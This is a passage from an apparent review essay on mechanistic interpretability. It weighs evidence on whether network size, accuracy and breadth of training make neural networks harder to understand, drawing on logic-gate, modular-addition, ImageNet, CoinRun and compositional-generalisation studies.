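A random network 750 times larger than the 432-parameter one is therefore easier to analyse in this way. The two problems differ, since the first is to estimate the average output of a network that does nothing useful and the second is to estimate a trained network's accuracy. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of parameters matters less than the structure training gives them. Training can make particular deviations from the bell curve important, and ARC's method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC later launched a contest to improve these estimates, again using random networks, because good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models".

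*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the method, conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling if it also uses the record of how training produced the weights. If that is right, trained networks are hard to explain partly because people usually try to explain them from the finished weights alone.

AlgZoo can't show which of the three factors makes a network hard to understand, because they don't vary separately. The 432-parameter network has 16 units and the ten-parameter one has 2, but the larger network also works on lists of ten numbers instead of two, and its accuracy is 95.3% instead of almost 100%. The larger network might even be hard to understand because it is too small for its task. The tidy solution needs 22 units, so a network with 16 may have to use each unit for several purposes. That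 would fit Olah's idea that weak networks use confused concepts because they lack capacity. One could test this by training wider networks on the same ten-number lists and checking whether their units are easier to interpret.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues changed one factor at a time in their logic-gate networks, but they measured the uniqueness of explanations, not their completeness. They searched for explanations in two ways because interpretability researchers use both.

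The circuit-first method finds circuits that give the right answers on their own, then fits logic gates to their units. The algorithm-first method starts with a formula and looks for units that represent its intermediate values. For example, XOR can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". To test whether a unit represents "A or B", researchers run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, record the unit's activity, and paste it into a run on 1 and 0. This should change "A or B" from 1 to 0, and by the formula the output should change from 1 to 0 too. The unit passes if the output matches the formula for every combination of inputs to the two runs.

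When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew enormously:

| Method | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

The number of weights rose only from 10 to 40. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

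Some increase in the count is unavoidable, since a wider network has more subsets to try. But Méloux and colleagues had thought the count might fall instead, because a network with spare units could leave most of them inactive. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

Adding gates had the opposite effect, though the count stopped changing significantly beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected that a network trained on more gates would use its units more efficiently, perhaps leaving a smaller part of the network for each gate. The result is evidence against the view that broader training always makes a network harder to understand, although four logic gates are a very limited kind of breadth.

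They also varied the networks' accuracy, keeping size and task the same. Training to a much lower loss made little difference. Slightly fewer algorithms fitted the networks with the lowest losses, and the number of circuits stayed the same except in the least accurate networks, which had fewer. So in these experiments, capability mattered far less than width, at least within a task that every network could eventually do almost perfectly.

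Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that passed the tests even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that training built the proposed algorithm into the network.

The problem persists in a somewhat larger network. Researchers trained one with about 117,000 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then tested circuits in its last few layers, which have only three units each, and found 3,209 that worked. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

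### Different networks, different algorithms

Even if each network had only one explanation, it might not apply to another network trained on the same task. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In 2022, researchers found that a small transformer trained to do this treated the numbers as angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method.

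Both methods place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The "pizza" algorithm instead averages the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 12:30. Doubling that angle gives 1 o'clock, which is the correct answer to 10 + 3. The network does the equivalent of this doubling with absolute values, so it never has to multiply the inputs. In coordinates, the average is

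$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The first factor shows the method's weakness. For example, 10 and 4 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Some networks get around this weakness by combining the results of several imperfect pizzas with different values of $w$.

Zhong and colleagues found the clock in a transformer with trainable attention, the part that lets a transformer combine information from different inputs. They found the pizza in a version with fixed attention. As they varied the width and the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some learned more complicated methods that didn't use circles. Tests can tell the clock and the pizza apart, so they aren't just two explanations of one network. For instance, only the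 pizza network responds in the same way to small changes in either input. Someone who has explained one network therefore can't assume that the next one works in the same way, even if it has the same task and data.

Researchers have disagreed more directly about networks that learn group multiplication. A typical task is to combine two ways of shuffling five objects and name the resulting shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), argued that networks trained on the same kind of task instead sort shuffles into families, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and use these to narrow down the answer.

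In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross then tried to turn the explanations into proofs of how accurate the networks are. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee. With a fuller explanation that drew on both, they proved at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects. Both earlier teams were careful and had found real structure in these networks, but it took this stricter test to show that their explanations were incomplete.

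How much solutions vary also depends on the task and the size of the network. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe experiments on 3,400 recurrent networks and four tasks, such as remembering a value through a delay or tracking a position from a series of movements. In each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points. They stopped training each network soon after it reached a fixed error for its task, so capability hardly differed within each group of 50. They compared the networks' weights, how their activity changed over time, and their responses to sequences twice as long as any in training.

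On harder tasks, with added independent inputs and outputs, longer delays or extra goals, the networks' activity was more alike, and so were their responses to the longer sequences. Their weights, however, differed more. On a hard task, an explanation of how activity changes over time may therefore carry over from one network to another, while an explanation that depends on the exact weights would need more rework.

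Huang and Rajan found that wider networks were more alike in all three ways. They compared separate networks with one another, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a single network, so the latter's finding of far more explanations in wider networks does not contradict this result. Fifty wide networks could all work in much the same way, and thousands of descriptions of each one could still pass the tests.

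A researcher who simply makes a network wider might not see the convergence that Huang and Rajan found. Widening a network usually makes training "lazier", meaning that the network relies more on the random features it started with and learns fewer new ones. Lazier networks have more varied activity, so Huang and Rajan adjusted the training to keep wider networks from becoming lazier.

### Are these standards too strict?

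One objection is that nobody holds large models to these standards. A researcher who finds a readable feature in a language model doesn't have to derive the model's accuracy from its weights or show that no other explanation fits. By ordinary standards, tiny networks look quite easy to understand. People can describe the clock algorithm in a few sentences, and a simple formula predicts the activity of four units in the 432-parameter network very well.

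The objection is right that it would be unfair to judge a tiny network by ARC's standard and a language model by readability. But the tiny networks still do better when both face ARC's strict standard. The ten-parameter network passes and the 32-parameter one probably does. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's returning executive director, notes that nobody can work out from the internals of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple maths problems, and that the only option is to run the model and see.

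But the strict tests also reveal problems that looser tests don't detect. The two earlier accounts of group multiplication were convincing until researchers tried to use them in proofs. An equally incomplete explanation of a large model would be harder to catch, because nobody can list the alternatives or check every input.

ARC goes further and says that fully understanding its AlgZoo models is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding large language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain everything. But people may be able to learn something useful about a language model without first fully understanding the AlgZoo models, since a language model has far more units and might do the same task in a tidier way.

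ARC's standard also doesn't require an explanation that a person could follow, which is part of what most people mean by understanding. Its researchers want an algorithm that finds mechanistic estimates automatically, and they say that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this approach. Such an algorithm could predict the 95.3% correctly without producing an explanation that anyone could follow. *Returning to ARC* bets that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, but puts the odds at less than even.

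## Are larger or more accurate vision models harder to read?

Researchers have trained hundreds of networks to sort ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 categories, so these networks are good for checking whether size or accuracy affects readability. In the largest comparison, more accurate networks had somewhat less readable units. But the test used in that comparison has a flaw, and another measure gives a partly opposite result.

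### The forced-choice test

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked crowd workers to judge one unit at a time. Participants saw nine pictures that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

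A participant can answer correctly by noticing something that a new photograph shares with one of the two groups, and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, its nine strongest pictures will probably all show birds, and someone who thinks it detects beaks will do just as well. Synthetic pictures are meant to solve this problem. A program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible, so in theory the image contains only what the unit responds to. But participants did worse with synthetic examples than with photographs on every network where the researchers tried both.

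There were two reasons to expect bigger networks and datasets to make units easier to understand. A bigger network has more units, so fewer features should have to share each one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more familiar features. The nine networks in the study ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two pairs with the same design but different training data. One network in each pair was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 answers passed the attention checks.

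With photographs as examples, all nine networks scored around 80%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Scores did not improve with the number of parameters or the amount of data, and they did not depend on the networks' ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. With synthetic examples, the more accurate networks scored somewhat lower. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the most modern designs did worse.

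The study could have missed small effects. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a sample of 84 units per network to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice.

The scores of 80% also overstate how well people understood the units, because participants were much worse at predicting a unit's less extreme behaviour. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top, scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, they fell almost to the level of guessing. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the new one.

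### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program tuned to match human judgements of how similar two pictures are.

Let $q^+$ be the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that activates it weakly. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of nine examples, and $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. After rearranging the terms, the probability of a correct choice is

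$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \alpha\big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly similarity affects the choice. The first bracket is positive if the correct photograph looks more like the strong examples than the wrong one does. The second is positive if the wrong photograph looks more like the weak examples. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

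Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The brackets are 0.25 and 0.1, so if $\alpha$ is 6, the probability of a correct choice is 89%. If the strong examples carried no information, the first bracket would be zero, but the second alone would still give a probability of 65%. A high score can therefore come partly from ruling out the wrong photograph.

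The program's scores closely match those of the human participants. The correlation between the two is 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units, where the limited number of human answers per unit caps it at about 0.82. The researchers then recruited 236 new participants to test the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested. The program predicted that people would be right about 99% of the time on the high-scoring units and about 60% on the low-scoring ones, and the human results were close to this.

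Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Having people score them would have cost over a billion dollars.

### Accuracy, width and training time

The average scores of the 835 networks range only from about 80% to 91%, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate networks tend to score lower, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. Accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in readability between networks.

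Most of the difference comes from the least readable units. The best units score around 95% in nearly every network, but some networks have many that score just above 50%, which means the program could hardly find any pattern in them. A typical unit in an accurate network may therefore be about as readable as one in GoogLeNet, even if the network's average is lower.

The features behind the low-scoring units might still be readable. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 85%, and the resulting features averaged up to 92%. Autoencoders made little difference in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 91%. This comparison covers only one layer from each network, but it suggests that ResNet-50's features are about as clear as GoogLeNet's and are spread across more units.

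As the crowding explanation predicts, units in wider layers have higher scores, especially in convolutional and linear layers, where the correlation between width and score is 0.94. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the averages of just five groups of layers, whose scores differ by only a few points. The researchers also measured each layer's width relative to the rest of its network, and wide layers often differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as their depth in the network. So the result does not show that widening a whole network would make it more readable. In the 2023 experiment, a widened version of ResNet-50 had no clear advantage over the ordinary one.

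Comparing finished networks cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of design, data and size, but following a single network through training can, because the other three stay the same while accuracy rises. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and scored its units for readability after each one. The average score jumped to about 93% in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined over the rest of training as accuracy rose.

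Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because even these help a little. For example, a blue picture is more likely to show a fish. Later training replaces these with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. If so, greater capability would make a network harder to understand long before it exceeds human ability. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the examples they looked at.

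### Why SemanticLens gives a different ranking

By contrast, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that among convolutional networks, the older family that includes GoogLeNet and the ResNets, smaller and less accurate models were usually less readable. ResNet-18, a narrow network, had more polysemantic units than larger ResNets. A ResNet-50 trained longer and to higher accuracy had clearer units than the standard version. Vision transformers, a newer family, were less readable than the ResNets.

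Their method collects the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and crops them to the part that matters. A model trained on images and text then represents each crop as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The unit's "clarity" is the average similarity between pairs of crops. To measure polysemanticity, the method splits the crops into two clusters and calculates how far apart the clusters are in meaning. In user studies with more than 218 participants, these measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

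Architecture could explain part of the conflict. If transformers are both more accurate and less readable than most convolutional networks, readability could fall with accuracy across all 835 networks even if it rises with accuracy among the convolutional ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that transformers might be less readable because of their activation functions. ResNets use ReLU, so high activity usually indicates a particular pattern in the input, while many vision transformers use other activation functions that make it easier to mix several signals in one unit. Their comparison may also be unfair to transformers. Their usual cropping method didn't work on transformers, so they used a rougher one, which could have left more distracting background in the pictures and lowered the clarity scores.

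In one of the two studies, ResNet-50's units became less readable as training continued, but in the other, the version with more training was clearer. Architecture cannot explain this difference. A more likely reason is that the studies measured different layers. Dreyer and colleagues measured only the penultimate layer, whereas the 2024 score covers every layer except the first and last. Longer training could make units near the output more specific to one category while making those in earlier layers more complicated.

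The measures also give high scores to different things. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop. The standard ResNet-50 has a unit for mop-like texture, which it uses to recognise both Komondors and mops. The version with more training has a unit just for the dog. Pictures of one breed are more alike in meaning than a mix of dogs and mops, so the specialised unit should get a higher clarity score. But "mop-like strands" is also easy to understand, and a program that compares how pictures look might rate both units highly.

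So the choice of layer and measure probably explains the disagreement about ResNet-50, while architecture may explain some of the wider pattern. Researchers could check this by applying both measures to only the penultimate layers of the 835 networks, separately for each family. The two studies agree about width, as one found more polysemantic units in narrow networks and the other found lower scores in narrow layers.

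### How much does the flaw in the forced-choice test matter?

Colin and colleagues reran the forced-choice test with nearly uninformative examples, keeping the weak examples but replacing the nine strong ones with images from the middle of a ranking of 50,000. Participants still beat chance, scoring 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). ResNet-50 had led the original test by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 had the larger gain over its baseline, about 26 percentage points compared with 23.

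The correction shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking. Each baseline is uncertain by plus or minus about two points, and the original scores are uncertain too. The result also depends on how one corrects for elimination. A participant who starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, and one who starts at 53.6% can gain at most 46.4. As a share of the possible gain, both networks score about 57%.

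This weakens any conclusion that depends on differences of a few points between networks. The 2023 study still provides no evidence that bigger networks or datasets make units more readable. But it can't rule out an effect, because nobody knows the baselines of the other seven networks, and different baselines could hide one. For the same reason, the low scores of the newest designs are weak evidence that units have become less readable.

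The negative correlation across 835 networks is also less certain than the large sample suggests. The networks' average scores span only 11 points, and the baselines of just two networks differed by more than six. Like the participants, the program can benefit from elimination, because of the second bracket in its formula. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above 50%, apparently because its units responded to colour. If less accurate networks tend to have higher baselines, part of the correlation comes from the test. This would be easy to check by running the program with uninformative examples on all 835 networks. Colin and colleagues' main study used tests without this shortcut and found no significant correlation between accuracy and readability, but with only six networks it could have detected only a very strong relationship.

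Conclusions about large differences within a single network are safer. Elimination probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 30 points between the easiest and hardest units. The sharp drop in scores with less extreme photographs also holds, since it appeared within the same networks. The decline during ResNet-50's training is harder to judge because the baseline could have changed as the units did, even though the network's size was fixed. Early units that respond to simple colours might make elimination especially easy, because their weakest examples would look alike too.

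### Is InceptionV1 clearer than AlexNet?

Olah's claim that networks become more readable as they approach human ability rested partly on InceptionV1 being clearer than AlexNet. These studies support the InceptionV1 half of that comparison. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, did at least as well as every other network in the human test and ranked first of 835 in the automated one.

Some of GoogLeNet's lead in the human test may come from the choice of units. The researchers took its units only from the last layers of its main blocks, but for most other networks they also included normalization layers, which later scored lower for readability than convolutional layers on the automated measure. The choice of units cannot explain GoogLeNet's first place in 2024, when the program scored units throughout each network. A high baseline remains a possible explanation because nobody has measured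 GoogLeNet's.

AlexNet was not among the nine networks in the human test, and the 2024 paper reports no separate score for it. Nearly all the networks in these studies are newer than GoogLeNet, so the results provide little evidence about whether readability was rising before 2014. But they cast doubt on Olah's expectation that readability would then keep improving until networks reached about human level. If it had, many later, more accurate networks should have been more readable than GoogLeNet, and none was.

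Readability rose and then fell during the training run, as Olah described, but it peaked after one epoch out of 100, when the network still had most of its learning to do. The fall therefore began far too early for superhuman concepts to have caused it. The SemanticLens results fit Olah's account better, since small networks had more polysemantic units and the more accurate ResNet-50 had clearer ones. But those results cover only the layer closest to the output, where a unit can look clear because it responds to a single category that people have already named.

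## Does broader training make an image-processing network easier or harder to read?

The networks in the ImageNet comparisons differed much more in size and accuracy than in what they learned from. Two other studies are more relevant to breadth, and they found opposite results. In 2020, researchers found that a game-playing network became much easier to read when they trained it on more varied levels of the game. In 2026, Colin and colleagues found that foundation models, which learn from very broad collections of pictures, were harder to read than a conventional image classifier of the same size. However, the foundation models differed from the classifier in several ways at once, whereas the game study changed little except breadth.

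### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so a network can train on any number of different layouts. The network in the 2020 study received one small image of the game at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. From each image, it chose the next move and estimated its chance of getting the coin.

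The researchers looked for features by working out how much each unit in a layer raised or lowered that estimate. Let $a$ be the layer's activity and $F$ the part of the network that turns this activity into the estimate. Each unit's share of the credit is

$$\text{credit} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\nabla F$ lists how fast the estimate changes with each unit and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists unit by unit. The formula turns the layer up from zero to its real activity and adds up each unit's effect on the way. If the estimate were the product of two units with activities 2 and 3, each would get a credit of 3, and the credits would add up to the correct total of 6. Using only the slopes at the end point would give each unit 6 and count everything twice.

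The researchers then grouped units that tended to get credit together. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, many of these groups had obvious meanings, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights so that it no longer affected later layers. The share of levels that the network lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The feature did what its label suggested, but it accounted for less than half of the network's ability to avoid buzzsaws.

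The other layers were much harder to read. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the readable layer was the one that located objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised colour combinations. Its rules are also simple, and the late layers mixed objects in ways that the researchers couldn't decipher. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only ..." at that level. They reasoned that people can read a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network need not learn general features if it can do well by memorising. They thought a feature also has to be useful for the task, so variety alone isn't enough.

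The pattern across layers suggested the hypothesis, so it can't also count as a test of it. For a test, the researchers trained networks of the same design on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two of the researchers separately rated eight features in each network. They checked whether a feature kept picking out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. These are the averages over both networks and, for readability, all four ratings:

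| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The number of parameters can't explain the rise in readability, because it was the same for every network. Capability is harder to rule out, because although all the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, those with broader training did better on new levels. Between 3,000 and 30,000 training levels, however, success on new levels rose by 9 points, while the readable share rose by 50. The researchers think that generalisation links breadth to readability, because the general features that help a network on new levels are also the ones that people can recognise.

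The ratings were subjective and noisy. At 100 levels, one of the four ratings was 52.5% and the others were between 4% and 15%, so the apparent dip after 100 levels comes from that one rating. The raters were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but could sometimes guess, because a network that has memorised its levels makes smoother estimates. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which makes a trend more likely to appear. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, all four ratings at 100,000 levels were at least 70%, so these flaws are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

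Feature visualisation, which generates images of what a unit responds to, failed even on the broadly trained network. It often produces recognisable shapes for networks trained on ImageNet, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour. Adding noise, changing the method's settings and retraining on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork didn't help. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects from a few telltale pixels, a strategy that works within the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. If so, random artwork doesn't add useful variety when the network can still win by such shortcuts.

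CoinRun's levels also all have the coin at the far right. When other researchers later put it elsewhere, a network trained on the ordinary game ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Nothing in the ordinary levels, however many it saw, trained the network to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. People who found its coin feature could easily have concluded that it was trying to get the coin.

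### Later evidence for the hypothesis

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) show in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* how too little data could make a network's features unreadable. They varied the number of training examples given to the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had two dimensions and 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time. With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves. Six examples would form a hexagon, while the directions for the 10,000 features looked randomly scattered. With many examples, the network arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number, neither the examples nor the features looked tidy.

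In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reports that the network switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, which took about 10,000 examples. The result was less clear in networks with more dimensions. A narrowly trained network may therefore look unreadable only because people are searching for general features when it has memorised individual cases. The CoinRun networks trained on 100 levels fit this description. They seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each level, and their features picked out irrelevant objects in the background.

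Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of variety and amount of training data separately in ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained it from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape, using only some of the possible combinations, then tested it on the rest. Up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. Adding new combinations helped, as did giving each property more possible values while keeping the number of pictures fixed.

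The variety also changed how the network represented the pictures. Uselis and colleagues measured how nearly its activity for a combination was the sum of one direction for each property:

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} \approx u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{circle}} .$$

If this holds exactly, anyone who has recorded the activity for a blue square, a red circle and a red square can work out the activity for a blue circle by adding the first two and subtracting the third. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 directions describe all 100 combinations.

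When the network had seen less than 10% of the combinations, a probe trained on its activity could not read the properties reliably. At 25% to 75%, a probe could read them perfectly, but the activity did not closely match a sum of separate parts, one for each property. Such sums accounted for more than 80% of the variation in activity only when the network had seen more than 75% of the combinations. So a probe can find a concept well before the network represents it in a simple way. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* gives more support for simply using more data and bigger networks, but only if the training data cover enough of the possible tasks.

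The study that most clearly separates breadth from capability is on language rather than vision. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small language models, all with the GPT-2 Small architecture, to continue patterns of made-up words. After an example such as "dax wug wug", where the second word repeats, the model had to complete "fep lor" with "lor". After "dax wug dax", where the first word repeats, the right answer was "fep".

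A model could solve this by representing the abstract rule. To check, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third word over many examples of each rule, then added the difference between the averages to a new case. If the model stores the rule in that activity, this should change its answer to the one the other rule would give. The answer changed this way 5% of the time in models trained on 100 words and two rules, and 95% of the time in models trained on the same words and ten rules. They made both measurements when the models first reached 95% accuracy on ordinary tests, so the difference was not due to capability on those tests.

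They also trained models in which some words always played the same role in a pattern. These models could answer correctly by memorising each word's role, and they did so with nearly perfect ordinary accuracy. Changing the stored rule flipped 98% of answers when no words had fixed roles and almost none when all of them did. The models performed equally well on the task as it appeared in training, but a simple abstract explanation was true only of those with varied training. Models with small vocabularies also learned the abstract rule eventually if training continued long enough, so breadth was not strictly necessary.

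These two studies measured whether a simple description of the network was correct, not whether people could read its features. People need the description to be correct before they can explain the network correctly, but they may still fail to find it. Uselis and colleagues also tested the foundation models CLIP and DINOv2 and found only part of the additive structure. Accuracy on new combinations was over 90% for some properties but poor for others. Even very large collections of pictures leave out most combinations. In one with 400 million captioned pictures, many ordinary pairs of words, such as "tiny seat", are rare or missing. Data that cover many subjects may therefore still include few of the ways properties can combine.

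### Why foundation models did worse

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S were supervised, meaning that they learned from pictures with category labels. The other four were foundation models about the size of ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and tested the autoencoder's features instead of the network's single units. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three features that mattered most to each network's classification.

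In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new picture. Let $p$ be the share of the new picture where the feature is weaker than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share where it is weaker than its own average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,(p-p_\mu)/(1-p_\mu) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the feature is weaker than average across 70% of the picture, a click where it is stronger than in 85% of the picture scores 0.75. A click where the feature's strength is exactly average scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

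In the naming task, the researchers used a separate model trained on pictures and text to measure how well each participant's description matched the nine pictures that activated the feature most. The chance level was 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, describes the pointing task more briefly and adds each network's accuracy on ImageNet. The last column shows how much of the variation in a network's activity the autoencoder reproduced.

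| Network | Pointing score (%) | Description match | Agreement between people | ImageNet accuracy | Activity reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9% | 72% |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2% | 71% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2% | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9% | 82% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0% | 90% |
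| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0% | 80% |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on pointing, description match and agreement. It also came out ahead of all four when each of six other programs scored the descriptions. People's own sense of understanding was a poor guide, since they felt most confident about DINOv2's features, which came last on pointing and agreement.

The autoencoders reproduced more of the activity in every foundation model than in either supervised network. SigLIP had the worst descriptions but the best reconstruction. So the foundation models look harder to understand by readability, but easier by how much of their activity the autoencoders capture. The reconstruction scores don't measure how much of each network's behaviour the features explain, but they make it unlikely that poor autoencoders caused the low readability.

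What best predicted readability was locality, or how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps of where each feature was active. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a heatmap with four pixels, activity in one pixel gives 1, activity spread evenly over two gives 0.59, and activity spread evenly over all four gives 0. Across the six networks, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing scores and 0.99 with description match. A feature that covers a dog's ear gives people something definite to name, while one that covers half the picture leaves them guessing what the different parts have in common.

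The scoring method for clicks probably didn't create this result. Random clicks score lower on local features, because most of the picture is below the feature's average. They average 0.30 if 90% of the picture is below that average, compared with 0.50 if half is. But the result comes from only six networks, and the researchers tested about 30 correlations, so a stronger test would check whether local features are also easier to read than diffuse ones within the same network.

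Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, useful for the task but hard for people to understand. Their results give this idea little support. CLIP's pointing score is six points lower than ViT-B's, although CLIP is no more accurate on ImageNet. DINOv3 is as accurate as DINOv2 but scores almost nine points higher on pointing. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which is a simpler explanation for that difference. A diffuse feature could also confuse people without being superhuman, if it just mixes an object with its surroundings.

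### Was breadth the cause?

The study did not vary breadth of training separately from the training task. Training a network to name categories directly encourages features that match human categories. Training it to match pictures to captions, or on pictures alone, encourages such features less, even if the pictures are no more varied.

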